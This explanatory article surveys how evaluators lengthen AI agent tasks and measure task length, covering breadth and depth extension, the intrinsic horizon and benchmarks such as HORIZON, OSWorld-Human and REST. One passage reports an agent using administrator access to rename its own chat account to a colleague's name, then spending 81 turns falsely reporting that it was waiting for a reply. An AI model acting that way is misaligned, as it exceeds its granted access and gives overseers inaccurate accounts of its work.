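# Stretching tasks to test AI agents: breadth extension, depth extension and the intrinsic horizon

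## Why the length of an agent's task is hard to measure

Evaluators stretch tasks to test how well AI agents handle long work. They take a short task that an agent can already do, build longer versions, and record how often the agent still succeeds as the task grows. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure a task's length, which makes it hard to use the easier method of collecting short and long tasks and comparing the results. The most readily available measure, the number of steps an agent took, depends on the agent as much as on the task.

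### Agents, turns and success rates

In this field, an agent is a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a web browser, a command line, a database or a simulated robot. The model receives an instruction, then observes the state of the environment, chooses an action and reads the result, repeating this loop until it stops or runs out of budget. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the HORIZON benchmark, includes memory in the loop. After each action, the agent updates a record of what has happened and chooses the next action partly from that record, so a mistake in one cycle can carry over into later ones.

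The model needs software around it, called a harness or scaffold, to do any of this. The harness passes commands to the environment, returns the output and may shorten the record when it grows too long for the model to read. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The harness matters particularly for long tasks. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), describes it as a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness.

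A turn is one reply by the model, together with the output it gets back. One turn can include several actions, so the number of turns can differ from the number of actions. An agent that creates a folder, writes a file into it and runs the file has taken three actions, perhaps in three turns or perhaps in one. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) examined command-line tasks in which a single reply can contain a whole script with branches and loops, which the harness runs before the model sees any output.

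A benchmark is a collection of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A grader, which can be a program or a person, decides whether each run succeeded. A good grader usually inspects the environment instead of relying on the agent's report. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end by writing that it has booked a flight, but the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. Because a model's output varies between runs, evaluators run each task several times. The success rate is the share of runs that the grader accepts, and it can easily be 90% on one task and 50% on another in the same benchmark.

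### Long runs and long tasks

An agent might take 50 actions to log in to a website because it keeps entering the password in the wrong field. Wang, Bai and colleagues don't count repeated failure at the same sub-task as work on a long problem, because the task itself is short.

An evaluator who sorted tasks by the number of recorded actions would classify this task as long, and would then find that long tasks have low success rates. That finding would be circular, because the run's length would seem to explain the failure when the failure had made the run long.

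The remedy is to distinguish required length from realized length. Required length is how much the task demands of anyone who does it well, while realized length is the number of actions, turns or tokens that a particular agent used in a particular run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction and notes that repeated failures can make a twenty-operation task take eighty operations.

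They also describe a run in which the two lengths differed greatly. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, but only two of those actions, renaming the account and messaging the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent.

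Counting turns only in successful runs excludes the loops in failed ones, but the count still depends on the agent's working habits. Huang and colleagues found 170 command-line tasks on which a successful run had taken between six and ten turns. They then gave models a turn limit, told them about it, and stopped them when they reached it. On 96 of the 170 tasks, at least one of two models succeeded in a single turn. The extra turns in the original runs may have been sensible caution, such as checking work, but the 96 tasks did not require them.

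Realized length can also be shorter than the task requires. An agent that gives up early on a demanding task leaves a short record, and someone who reads only that record could not tell the task from an easy one.

The term "long-horizon" causes some of the confusion, because writers often use it for three different properties, which Chen and colleagues separate. The horizon is a property of the task, the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. Context length is a property of the model, the amount of text it can attend to at once. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and concerns whether information from one step or session is still available in a later one. A long task doesn't always need a long context, because a harness can summarize as it goes, and a model with a very large context may be used only for short tasks.

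### Five measures in common use

Evaluators still need a number to report, and most of them choose one of the five below.

| Measure | What it mixes together |
|---|---|
| Turns | What the task demands, and how many commands the model packs into one reply |
| Tool calls | Necessary operations, retries, optional checks, and the agent's decision about when to stop |
| Tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) | The amount of work, the wordiness of the model and its tools, and how often the harness sends the same record again |
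| Clock time | The work, the speed of the computers that serve the model, and the wait for slow commands |
| Time a human needs | The number of steps, the difficulty of each, and how well the person already knows the material |

The number of rounds and tokens used on a task varies widely between agents, even when the tasks are identical. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 17 models on the same 46 command-line tasks, using the same harness for all but one model. Average rounds per task ranged from 120 for GLM 5.1 to 435 for Hy3, and average tokens from 3.6 million for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.3 million for Hy3. GPT-5.4 used 302 rounds, while the stronger GPT-5.5 used 208. Since the tasks were the same, these differences must come from the agents and the conditions of the runs, which included a time limit. Of the runs that fell short of the pass mark, 79% ended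 when time ran out, so many of these counts show how much an agent did before it had to stop, not how much it would have needed to finish.

The number of tool calls varies just as widely when agents can decide when to stop. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) placed agents in small artificial worlds whose hidden rules they had to discover by experiment. In a simulated genetics laboratory, DeepSeek-V3 made about 71 calls when the number of experimental steps was fixed. When free to stop, it made about 12, while GLM-4.5 made about 133. Measured by tool calls, the task was therefore about eleven times as long for GLM-4.5 as for DeepSeek-V3 when both could choose when to stop.

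Counting the parts that the designer put into a task can also mislead. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) uses chains of up to twenty subtasks in which an agent sends requests to web services. In successful runs on the twenty-subtask chains, excluding those flagged by the benchmark's own screening, agents made a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask. An agent has to redo an earlier part only where the final result depends on it, and the designers kept such dependencies sparse.

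Clock time is probably the weakest of the five measures. On the 105 tasks that Huang and colleagues built themselves, the average run took 5.7 minutes with GPT-6.1 Sol and 39.5 minutes with MiMo-V2.6-Flash. The slower model took about seven times as long but used only one and a half times as many turns. Early failures do not explain the gap, because successful runs alone averaged 6.1 and 45.8 minutes.

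Two measures of task length do not depend on the agent being tested. The first is the time a skilled person needs, which the evaluation organisation METR uses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It measures how demanding a task is, so one slow, difficult step can count as much as fifty easy ones. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the second, the length of a reference run. A rule-based program carried out each simulated business task, and the tokens in its tool calls and their results were counted, from 64,000 for the shortest group of tasks to a million for the longest. This usefully gives each task the same stated length for every agent. But the count still depends on how the program works, including its repeated queries, and on how much text the tools return. A reference run therefore shows that a task can be done at a certain length, but not that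 it needs that length.

### Stretching one family of tasks

Even if length could be measured perfectly, its effect on performance would be hard to isolate by comparing benchmarks. Suppose one benchmark contains five-step shopping tasks and another contains two-hundred-step programming tasks, and an agent does worse on the second. The tasks also differ in subject, tools, grader and the difficulty of a typical step, so it is impossible to tell from the two success rates alone which of these differences caused the drop.

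Medical researchers face a similar problem when they study a drug's effects, because patients who happen to take a lot of it differ in many ways from patients who take a little. So they run a dose-response experiment, in which they give different doses to otherwise similar groups and plot the effect against the dose. Evaluators who stretch tasks do the same, with task length as the dose and success rate as the response. They stay within one family of tasks and, as far as they can, change only the length.

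Researchers vary the length of tasks in several ways. HORIZON uses nested sets, where each level contains all the tasks from the level below plus some longer ones. Wan and colleagues lengthen the chain of subtasks while keeping the simulated world, the tools and the difficulty labels fixed. Luo and colleagues varied the number of symbols from one to five in one of their artificial worlds, a grid of symbols with hidden effects, to find out whether agents failed because of the reasoning or the length.

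The plan requires a measure of dose that does not depend on the patient. For this Wang, Bai and colleagues use the intrinsic horizon, the fewest effective actions with which a task can be completed, however many a given agent takes. They raise it in two ways:

- **Breadth extension** joins independent tasks into one instruction. A robot that had to stack cubes now has to stack the cubes and line up some spheres as well. Neither job needs the result of the other, but the agent has to keep both goals in view and avoid knocking over the first while it does the second.
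- **Depth extension** keeps a single goal and inserts further states on the way to it. A database question that needed one filter now needs several before the answer comes out right. The added steps have to be necessary, because a step that an agent can leave out does not make the task any longer.

The comparison with medicine is inexact. A larger dose is more of the same drug, but a longer task usually also comes with a longer instruction and a longer record for the model to read, either of which could lower the success rate by itself. Stretching a task does remove the largest differences between short and long tasks, which are subject and tools, and so leaves fewer possible explanations for a difference in success rate.

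### From joined web tasks to audits

Researchers were joining tasks together before the practice had a common name. In November 2023, Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues linked simple web tasks with the words "and then" in *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web*. The success rate of agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell from 94.0% on the original tasks to 24.9% on the linked ones.

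Researchers applied the idea to reasoning problems in 2025. One test, REST, presented several independent questions together. *R-Horizon* (October 2025) linked mathematics problems into chains, in which each problem after the first requires a number calculated from the previous answer, and the model gets credit only if every answer is right. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a demanding school mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.3% on single problems and 24.6% on chains of five. For most of these problems, the model wrote one long response and had no environment to change or damage.

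In April 2026, HORIZON brought breadth and depth extension to agents and used one definition of length for tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. It recorded more than 3,100 runs by variants of GPT-5 and Claude 4. Newer models had overtaken these by the end of the year, so its success rates are now more out of date than its definitions.

Later work in 2026 addressed two questions that HORIZON had left open. The first was how to make lengthened tasks realistic, since the parts of a real job are seldom either wholly independent or arranged in a single line. APIFlow-Bench, in August, and SkillHorizon, in October, built workflows in which later activities draw on earlier results. SkillHorizon also added shared resources and changes that force an agent to revise work it has already done. The second question was whether an agent has to work through a lengthened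 task step by step. In November, Huang and colleagues audited 734 command-line tasks from six existing datasets and concluded that the automatic methods for generating such tasks had mostly added operations, many of which an agent could write into one script and run without reading any output in between. This matters for the intrinsic horizon because a count of necessary actions is the same whether an agent can plan them all at the start or has to discover each one from the result of the last.

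## The intrinsic horizon: the fewest actions a task requires

Wang, Bai and colleagues define the intrinsic horizon, or H*, as the minimum number of effective actions an optimal policy needs to complete a task. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. For example, they give H* = 8 for the instruction "find and purchase wireless headphones under $200". The eight actions start with a search, a price filter and a sort by rating, and end with the checkout.

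The eight actions in the example make a sensible shopping trip but may not be the fewest the task requires. The instruction gives a product and a price limit but doesn't mention ratings, so a shopper could follow it without sorting by rating. If the other seven actions are enough, H* is at most seven.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, a study of ways to train agents, give a stricter version of the definition:

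H*(x) = the minimum of |τ| over all runs τ with R(τ) = 1

Here x is the task, τ is a run, |τ| is the number of actions in the run, and R(τ) equals 1 when the grader accepts it. H* is the length of the shortest run that the grader would accept, even if no agent has produced that run. It depends on the instruction, the starting state of the environment, the available actions and the grader. A grader that accepts half-finished work makes H* smaller.

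### What each kind of evidence proves

Wang, Bai and colleagues name three ways to establish H*: expert demonstrations, oracle solvers and formal task specifications. These differ in how much they prove about H*.

If an expert completes a task in 12 actions, H* is at most 12. Another expert may later complete it in nine. Further demonstrations can lower this upper bound but can never show that it equals H*, because there might be a shorter route that nobody has tried.

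An oracle solver is a program that produces a correct solution, usually with access to information that the agent lacks. The rule-based program behind SkillHorizon carries out one solution, so the length of its run is only an upper bound on the minimum, like the length of the expert's. A program that tries every sequence of one action, then every sequence of two, and so on until one succeeds does find the minimum, because it has ruled out everything shorter. But the number of sequences grows very quickly with length. If every page of a website offers 20 things to click, there are 25.6 billion sequences of eight clicks. Better search methods can discard many sequences at once, but they need an exact model of the environment, which is easier to get for a small artificial world than for an online shop.

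A formal specification can make the search unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues used Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 blank cells and a rule that each action fills at most one cell. A puzzle with 15 blanks therefore needs at least 15 actions, and entering the right digits takes no more than 15, so H* is exactly 15.

This let Zheng and colleagues compare training methods at known lengths. The methods performed about equally well on puzzles with 5 and 10 blanks. At 15 blanks, their own method, which tries small random changes to the whole model, was 12.5 percentage points ahead of the best reinforcement-learning method. There were only 32 test puzzles at each length, so the lead amounts to about four puzzles. A board with fewer given digits may also require harder reasoning, so even when the length is provable, it may not be the only thing that changed.

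Most agent tasks have no such rule, and their designers rely on worked solutions. On its site, the HORIZON project asks contributors for an oracle solution at every extension level, preferably one that a program can verify. This solution shows that the task is solvable and gives an upper bound on the fewest actions it requires. The project also requires that an optimal policy cannot skip any step added by depth extension, but a worked solution can't support this claim about the lower bound. Stretching a task makes its designer more likely to miss a shortcut, and if agents find it, the evaluator will overestimate how much required work they can handle.

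### Lengths taken from human routes

In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) measured by hand the length of all 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark that uses desktop software such as spreadsheets, an image editor and a web browser. Many tasks came with a source, such as a forum answer explaining how to change a browser setting, and the researchers translated its advice into clicks and keystrokes. For the others, they worked out the steps themselves. Two computer science graduate students compiled the routes and checked each other's work. The team then carried out every route by hand on OSWorld's virtual machine and confirmed that the grader accepted it.

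The final check makes each length a reliable upper bound on the fewest actions a task requires, though not necessarily the minimum over everything a computer can do. The students allowed keyboard shortcuts but, outside the operating-system tasks, avoided scripts unless the source used one, because they thought a typical user wouldn't write one. They call the result the "minimal humanly-perceived steps", which is a fair label. An agent can take a shorter route. For each successful run, the scoring formula divides the human's steps by the agent's, so the result exceeds 1 when that happens.

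Some web agents take about as many steps as humans on the tasks they complete. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), OpenAI's Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference on its successful runs, while other agents averaged about 1.0 times. An average of 1.0 means either that nearly every successful run matched the reference or that some runs were shorter, in which case the reference was not the minimum for those tasks.

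OSWorld-Human reports that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. Abhyankar and colleagues calculated this range by dividing the best agent's success rate, 41.4%, by its efficiency score, which was 15.6% or 9.6% depending on how they counted steps. The efficiency score also penalizes long failed runs, so the ratio can exceed one even if an agent wastes no steps on the tasks it completes. For example, if all of an agent's successful runs matched the human length and its failed runs used half of the step limit on average, the same calculation would give a factor of two.

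The agents in the study are also out of date. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several newer models reportedly score above humans on OSWorld-Verified. The human routes describe the tasks, so they go out of date more slowly than the agents' scores and will need revising only where someone finds a shorter route.

### One task with three action sets

Abhyankar and colleagues give two lengths for every task. The single-action length counts each click, shortcut or piece of typing separately. The grouped length counts as one step all the actions that a user could correctly perform from the same screenshot, such as clicking on a cell, typing a formula and filling the column. Spreadsheet tasks average 13.2 single actions and browser tasks 5.8, but the grouped averages are 4.5 and 4.3. Both counts are correct, so whether spreadsheet tasks are much longer than browser tasks depends on which count is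 used.

H* therefore depends on both the task and the set of actions. A small shell task, adapted from one of the HORIZON runs, shows how much the action set can change H*. At the start, the agent knows the names of the seven log files in a folder, but not how often the word "error" occurs in each. It has to count the occurrences and create a results file with one line per log file. The table leaves out the agent's final signal that it has finished.

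| What one action can do | Shortest solution | H* for 7 files | H* for 30 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one file, or write one line | Read every file and write a line for each | 14 | 60 |
| Run a command on one file and add its output to the results | Run one command per file | 7 | 30 |
| Run any shell command on any number of files | Run one command on all the files | 1 | 1 |

Each of these values is a true minimum. With the first action set, the agent has to read seven files and write seven lines, and each action can read only one file or write only one line. With the second, each command handles only one of the seven files. With the third, one command is enough, and at least one is needed to create the results file. The agent in the HORIZON run used a single command for the whole job. Its output had eight lines instead of the seven the agent expected, but a corrected version would still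 be one command.

Stretching this task from 7 files to 30 makes it more than four times as long under the first two action sets, but doesn't change H* if the agent has an ordinary shell. Adding material lengthens a task only if the agent can't deal with all of it in one action.

The choice of action set can also affect how well a model learns. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks with the same decision rules and the same kind of reasoning but different numbers of required actions. As the number rose, training became unstable. A longer run gives the agent more chances to make a mistake and makes it harder to work out which decisions led to success or failure.

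Kim and colleagues then shortened the tasks by giving agents macro actions, which each combine several steps, or by dividing the goal into subgoals. Both methods made training more stable and improved performance on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Models trained on the shortened tasks also coped better with longer versions when tested. This is good evidence that the number of actions matters even when the reasoning stays the same. The evidence concerns training, however, and a finished agent might respond differently to the same change in length. The findings also mean that evaluators should not treat results with and without macro actions as coming from the same test, even if the instructions are identical.

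### Hidden facts, chance and open-ended work

The first value in the table, 14, holds only if the agent has to read the log files. A policy that already knew the seven counts would only need to write seven lines, so H* would be 7. The strict formula allows this because the grader would also accept a run of seven lucky guesses. The problem is worse for questions. Some HORIZON runs involve counting the files in a system folder, and an agent that guesses the right number finishes in one action.

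A useful definition has to exclude such runs. One way is to restrict it to policies that use only information the agent could have observed and that succeed reliably. The actions spent searching then count toward the task's length, but there is more than one way to count them. Suppose a robot needs a lipstick that is equally likely to be in any of four closed drawers. It has to open one drawer at best, 2.5 on average, and four at worst. Any of these numbers could reasonably be used in H*, so the evaluator has to state which one they used.

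In some tasks, nearly all the work is discovering information. Luo and colleagues, for example, built artificial worlds with hidden rules. Anyone who already knew the rules could report them immediately. In their test of length, they set the horizon level equal to the number of hidden rules. This measure is sensible for their purpose, but it doesn't count the actions a task requires.

Chance causes a similar difficulty. If a robot's gripper drops a block half the time, the shortest successful run contains one grasp, the average number of grasps is two, and no fixed number guarantees success. Chance also makes "optimal policy" ambiguous. A robot that checks its grip before moving on will use more actions than one that never checks, but will succeed more often. Wang, Bai and colleagues don't state which policy is optimal. An evaluator could settle this by choosing a required success rate, such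 as 95%, and taking the policy that reaches it with the fewest actions on average.

If a task requires ten independent requests to a web service, H* is ten even when an agent sends them all in one reply, because each request counts as an action. The sequential depth, which is the number of turns that must follow one another, can be much smaller.

Open-ended work is the hardest case, because the formula requires a grader that either accepts or rejects a run. Making a program faster, for example, has no natural finishing point. An evaluator can set one, such as a 10% improvement, but H* then depends on the threshold, and a 20% improvement might take three times as many actions. H* also understates the work in writing tasks if an agent can create a whole document in one action. A market analysis that would take a person a week then has an H* of 1. The time a skilled person needs, which METR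 uses, is a better measure for work like this.

### Where HORIZON departs from its definition

Wang, Bai and colleagues introduce H* carefully but report their results against another quantity, s, which has two meanings in their paper. They first define s, or compositional depth, as the largest number of decision nodes on any path through a task. An instruction of the form "if A holds, do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" has s = 3, and a purely sequential workflow has s = 1. These values are hard to derive from the definition, since the first example contains one decision and the second contains none.

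For breadth extension, they use s for the number of tasks joined together, which the caption to their main results calls the number of high-level subtasks. This meaning and the earlier one can give different values for the same task. Two unrelated shopping errands joined by "and then" contain no branches, so the combined task has s = 1 in the first sense and s = 2 in the second. "Extension level" is a clearer name for the second sense, which the results use.

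The difference between s and H* affects how much we can conclude from the results. Wang, Bai and colleagues require only that H* increase with the extension level, and the size of the increase varies. Each level typically adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task, and may add two or three filtering operations to a database task. Moving from level 1 to level 5 would therefore add four to eight steps to the operating-system task and eight to twelve to the database task.

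Uneven steps can also change the shape of a curve within a single domain. Suppose success falls by the same amount with every required action, but one extension level adds three actions while the others add one. The success rate will seem to drop suddenly at that level when plotted against s, although it would be a straight line when plotted against H*. A sudden drop on HORIZON's graphs may be real, but the evaluator would need the H* of each level to be sure.

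The sample entry on the project site adds to the uncertainty by giving an H_star of 1 for the task of buying the cheapest red item and then posting a review. According to the site's instructions, this field holds the intrinsic horizon of the base task. Even if the base task is only the purchase, one action seems far too few when buying headphones takes eight. The entry is a template with blank instructions, so the 1 may be a placeholder. It may also be a count of subtasks, in which case contributors who follow the example will submit numbers in a different unit from the paper's.

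### The task-state horizon

In *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents*, Wang and Li (2026) object that the number of actions leaves out much of what makes a long task hard. A robot has to put a lipstick into a bag. In one scene the lipstick is in plain view. In another it could be in any of several drawers, and someone might move it while the robot is working. Wang and Li treat the required action sequence as the same in both scenes, but in the second the robot has much more to find out and keep track of.

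They propose a measure called the task-state horizon (TSH). To calculate it, they take a shortest solution and list the facts that its decisions depend on but that the robot can't see when it makes them. They then record three numbers:

- the longest stretch of actions between learning a fact and using it for the last time
- the largest number of actions needed to bring a hidden fact into view
- the number of these facts that outside events change during the task.

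Suppose the robot sees at step 2 which shelf holds a brush and needs this information until step 12. It has to move a book and open a box to see the lipstick, and someone moves a jar that it also needs. If these are the most demanding cases in the task, the task's TSH is (10, 2, 1).

TSH has the same difficulties as H*, since it starts from a shortest solution and so depends on the same choice of actions. It also leaves out part of the search. The second number is the fewest actions that could reveal a hidden object. For an object in a closed drawer, that number is one, even if there are ten drawers and the robot has no idea which to open.

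Wang and Li tested 15 models on 84 simulated scenes, some on a tabletop and others across several rooms. Each scene had an undisturbed version and six versions with a disturbance, such as a failed action or an object that moved, making 588 episodes. In the main experiment, the agents received a symbolic description of what was visible, along with their 16 most recent actions. They could take up to 100 steps, and the shortest solutions averaged about 22 actions.

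GPT-5.5 did best, succeeding on 78.4% of tabletop tasks and 82.5% of indoor tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 was close behind on indoor tasks, at 80.4%, but succeeded on only 56.6% of tabletop tasks. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 23.1% of tabletop tasks, and 47.7% of its actions there were unnecessary repeats.

The results for individual scenes support the view that action counts leave a lot unexplained. Two scenes from the same family, both about putting away cosmetics, each require 30 actions and have 20 subgoals. Across all models and disturbances, agents succeeded in 5 of 105 runs (4.8%) on one and 21 of 105 (20.0%) on the other. Something other than family or length must account for most of the gap.

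Whether TSH explains such gaps is less clear. Wang and Li conclude that TSH-based measures are more closely associated with success than action length or the number of subgoals, both of which correlated only moderately with success across scenes. The strongest correlations were 0.69 for the share of attempted actions that were possible (on tabletop tasks) and -0.71 for the share of repeated actions (on indoor tasks). But these measures describe how the agents behaved, so they have the same flaw as realized length. A proper test would compare success with the scenes' TSH values, which this analysis did not include.

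The disturbances provide better evidence. Hiding a needed object behind something else lowered success by 10.4 percentage points on tabletop tasks and 4.4 points on indoor tasks, more than any other disturbance. Undoing a placement the robot had completed also creates extra work, but lowered success by only 2.7 and 1.5 points. Hidden facts therefore seem to make tasks harder in a way that a count of actions does not measure, though the two disturbances may not have added the same number of actions.

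### Comparing H* across domains

Wang, Bai and colleagues hope that H* will eventually allow comparisons between domains. In their hypothetical example, a success rate of 60% at H* = 15 on web tasks could be tentatively compared with 60% at H* = 8 on robot tasks. Even a tentative comparison seems too optimistic.

The main obstacle is that what counts as an action differs between domains. On a website it may be a click. In HORIZON's database tasks, the added steps are filtering operations, several of which fit into one query. The robots' four actions are returning to the starting position, moving a gripper to a given place, closing it and opening it. One "move" covers an entire arm movement, which an engineer could break down into hundreds of motor commands. The robot agent also writes its whole plan before acting, while the web agent sees the page again after each action. We therefore can't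 tell from the two values of H* whether eight robot actions without feedback are harder or easier than fifteen web actions with it.

Comparing relative growth doesn't solve the problem, because doubling the number of log files doubles H* for an agent that handles one file at a time but leaves it at 1 for an agent with a full shell. A task that is "twice as long" in one domain may therefore have no equivalent in another.

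H* is much more useful within one family of tasks, provided that the actions, the grader and the agent's initial knowledge stay the same. A version with H* = 10 then requires twice as many actions as a version with H* = 5, and the evaluator can meaningfully compare success on the two. Evaluators should publish the action set and the reference solution with any value of H*, so that other researchers can look for a shorter solution or count the same work in different units.

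## Breadth extension: joining independent tasks

Breadth extension puts several short tasks into a single instruction. Wang, Bai and colleagues give the intrinsic horizon of the joined task as

H*(s) = H*₁ + H*₂ + ... + H*ₛ + ε(s), where ε(s) ≥ 0

Here s is the number of base tasks, H*₁ to H*ₛ are their separate horizons, and ε(s) is the coordination overhead, meaning the extra actions an agent needs only because it has several tasks.

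Suppose an agent in an online shop has to find the total of the latest cancelled order (four actions), add a laundry detergent to the wish list (five) and post a product review (six). Returning to the home page after each of the first two tasks adds an overhead of 2, so the joined task has H* = 4 + 5 + 6 + 2 = 17.

### What the overhead contains

Wang, Bai and colleagues include three things in the overhead: switching between tasks, checking that work on one task has not disturbed another, and keeping track of progress. For example, a robot that has just stacked cubes may need to check whether it knocked a yellow cylinder out of place.

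Only the first of these clearly adds to H*. Returning to the home page is necessary if no other link leads to the next task. The model tracks progress in its record, which usually takes no action. Checks count only if H* describes a policy that has to succeed reliably, because the shortest run that the grader accepts doesn't include any. In HORIZON's robot experiments, the agent could not have made such checks because it planned everything in advance.

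The overhead can also be negative, which the formula rules out. One HORIZON web task joined a question about customers' opinions of a brush with two questions about the totals of the latest cancelled order and the latest pending order. Both totals are on the same orders page. If opening that page takes three actions, each order question has a horizon of three, and so does the pair. The separate horizons add up to six, so ε would have to be -3. If the count includes the signal that ends a run, joining all three tasks also saves two actions, because the joined task needs one signal instead of three.

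The HORIZON project site is stricter than the paper. Its instructions to contributors call for horizons that are additive across the joined tasks, which, taken literally, means zero overhead. The shopping example would have a horizon of 15 under the site's rule and 17 under the paper's. Contributors could avoid the conflict by listing each part's horizon and the overhead separately.

### Three conditions for independence

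The formula works only if the parts are independent, meaning that no part changes anything another part uses, the agent can do the parts in any order, and no part needs information another part produces. Each condition is easy to break by accident.

Shared state is the most common problem. A robot that pushes one cube aside to reach another changes the starting position for its next task. The gripper is shared too. In one failed HORIZON run, the robot picked up a cube and then tried to grasp a second one without putting down the first. On a shopping site, the shared object is often the cart. "Add this lamp to the cart" and "order the cheapest headphones" are both simple when the cart starts empty, but an agent that adds the lamp first may buy it along with the headphones. A grader that inspects the purchase would then reject the run.

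The sample breadth task on the HORIZON site, buying the cheapest red item and then posting a review, probably breaks the other two conditions. If the review is for the item just bought, the agent has to remember which item that was, and some shops accept reviews only from buyers. A review of an unrelated product would avoid both problems.

Evaluators could catch many of these cases by running the parts' oracle solutions in every order, of which there are only six for three parts, and confirming that the grader accepts each result. The test would not reveal every disturbance, because an agent may work less carefully than the oracle solution and break something that the oracle never touched.

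### Web tasks linked by "and then"

In 2023, Furuta and colleagues built CompWoB, a benchmark of 50 linked web tasks. They took the parts from MiniWoB, a collection of small simulated web pages with one job each, such as ticking boxes, entering a password or closing a dialog window. They chose combinations that made sense together, put the parts on one page and linked the instructions with "and then". Thirty of the tasks had two parts, and the longest had eight. Five instead required moving between pages, for instance from a login form to an email program.

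A run succeeded only if every part did. The page allowed an agent to write an email without logging in first, but the grader counted that run as a failure. The instruction and the grader therefore set the order of the parts, even where the page did not enforce it.

The agents that dropped from 94.0% to 24.9% were prompted with worked examples. Smaller models that Furuta and colleagues had trained on demonstrations of the single tasks scored lower on single tasks (85.4%) but much higher on joined ones (54.8%). The best trained model fell from 95.2% to 61.5%. The prompted agents may have dropped further because their examples showed only single tasks and some of their methods relied on prompts designed for each task. Using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 raised the best prompted method's score on joined tasks from 28.7% to 56.0%, still far below its score on single tasks.

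Furuta and colleagues also reworded each instruction so that the first job came last, as in "do B, after doing A". The required actions, their order and H* stayed the same, but the success rate fell from 24.9% to 18.0% for the prompted agents and from 54.8% to 31.0% for the trained ones. Some of the difficulty of a joined task therefore comes from working out what the instruction means. Success rates were also lower on tasks with longer instructions (a correlation of -0.58) and more deeply nested pages (-0.43), and adding parts can increase both.

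These models are now very old, so their scores are only of historical interest. On a newer version of the test, small models' success still falls steeply as the number of parts grows. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated 100 joined tasks at each size from three parts to eight in *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents*. Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 85% on three-part tasks to 19% on eight-part tasks, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 97% to 46%.

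They then had the agent pick one goal and the relevant section of the page, try an action in an isolated copy, and keep the successful attempts as examples for the full task. On tasks with eight parts, this raised success to 61% for Qwen3-8B and 88% for GPT-4o-mini. The models could evidently do much more of the work than they did at first, and crowded pages seem to have been part of the problem. But the method also gave the models practice attempts and checked each one, so we can't tell how much of the problem was crowding.

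### Several problems in one prompt

Joining tasks can lower performance even when there is no environment to disturb. In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) put several unrelated questions into one prompt and told the model to answer them one by one. They tested 34 models on seven sets of questions, mostly in mathematics, with up to 12 easy questions or five hard ones in a prompt. Every question appeared once in each position, so none had the advantage of always coming first.

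Pan and colleagues scored each answer separately and took the average, whereas CompWoB counts a task as a success only if every part succeeds. If joining questions didn't affect how well the model answered each one, the average would stay the same however many questions the prompt contained. A score that requires every part to succeed would still fall, because five independent parts with a 90% success rate would all succeed only 59% of the time. A drop in REST is therefore more direct evidence that the questions interfere with one another.

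On easy questions, the size of the drop depended on the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.2% on primary-school mathematics problems whether they were given singly or in groups, but a smaller model, S1.1-32B, fell from 89.8% to 61.1%. On hard questions, even DeepSeek-R1's score dropped. It scored 81.7% on single problems from the 2024 AIME, the school competition, and averaged 52.5% in groups of two to five. Models with similar scores on single questions could also differ widely on groups. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, two smaller relatives of DeepSeek-R1 scored 93.0% and 94.6% on single questions, but 66.8% and 89.0% in groups.

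Raising the response limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made a negligible difference, so lack of space was not the main reason. DeepSeek-R1 often skipped questions, especially later ones. Models generally did better on earlier questions and scored higher overall when the easy questions came before the hard ones. The weaker models tended to use much of their reasoning on the first question and leave too little for the rest.

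Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, measured this shortage of reasoning more closely. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three, rechecked its accuracy on them in fresh runs, and then joined them. Most models reasoned less about each question as the number of questions grew. In the median case, the reasoning per question was proportional to k^-0.54, where k is the number of questions, so a question in a group of ten got about 29% of the reasoning it would have got alone. The model cut its reasoning by roughly the same proportion on every question, which did no harm on easy questions but led to errors on those that needed long reasoning.

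The effect is smaller in recent models but persists. Claude Opus 5 lost about seven percentage points when graduate-level science questions that it had reliably answered alone were put in groups of ten. On the full question set, which includes questions it found hard, it lost less than one percentage point in groups of six.

It isn't clear how far this applies to agents. A model that writes one response has to divide its reasoning among all the questions, whereas an agent can reason again after each action. An agent may still reason less about each task when the list is long, but that would need a separate test.

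### Adding up difficulty

Difficulties may not add up even when horizons add up exactly. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing it, including the steps spent trying out and checking candidates.

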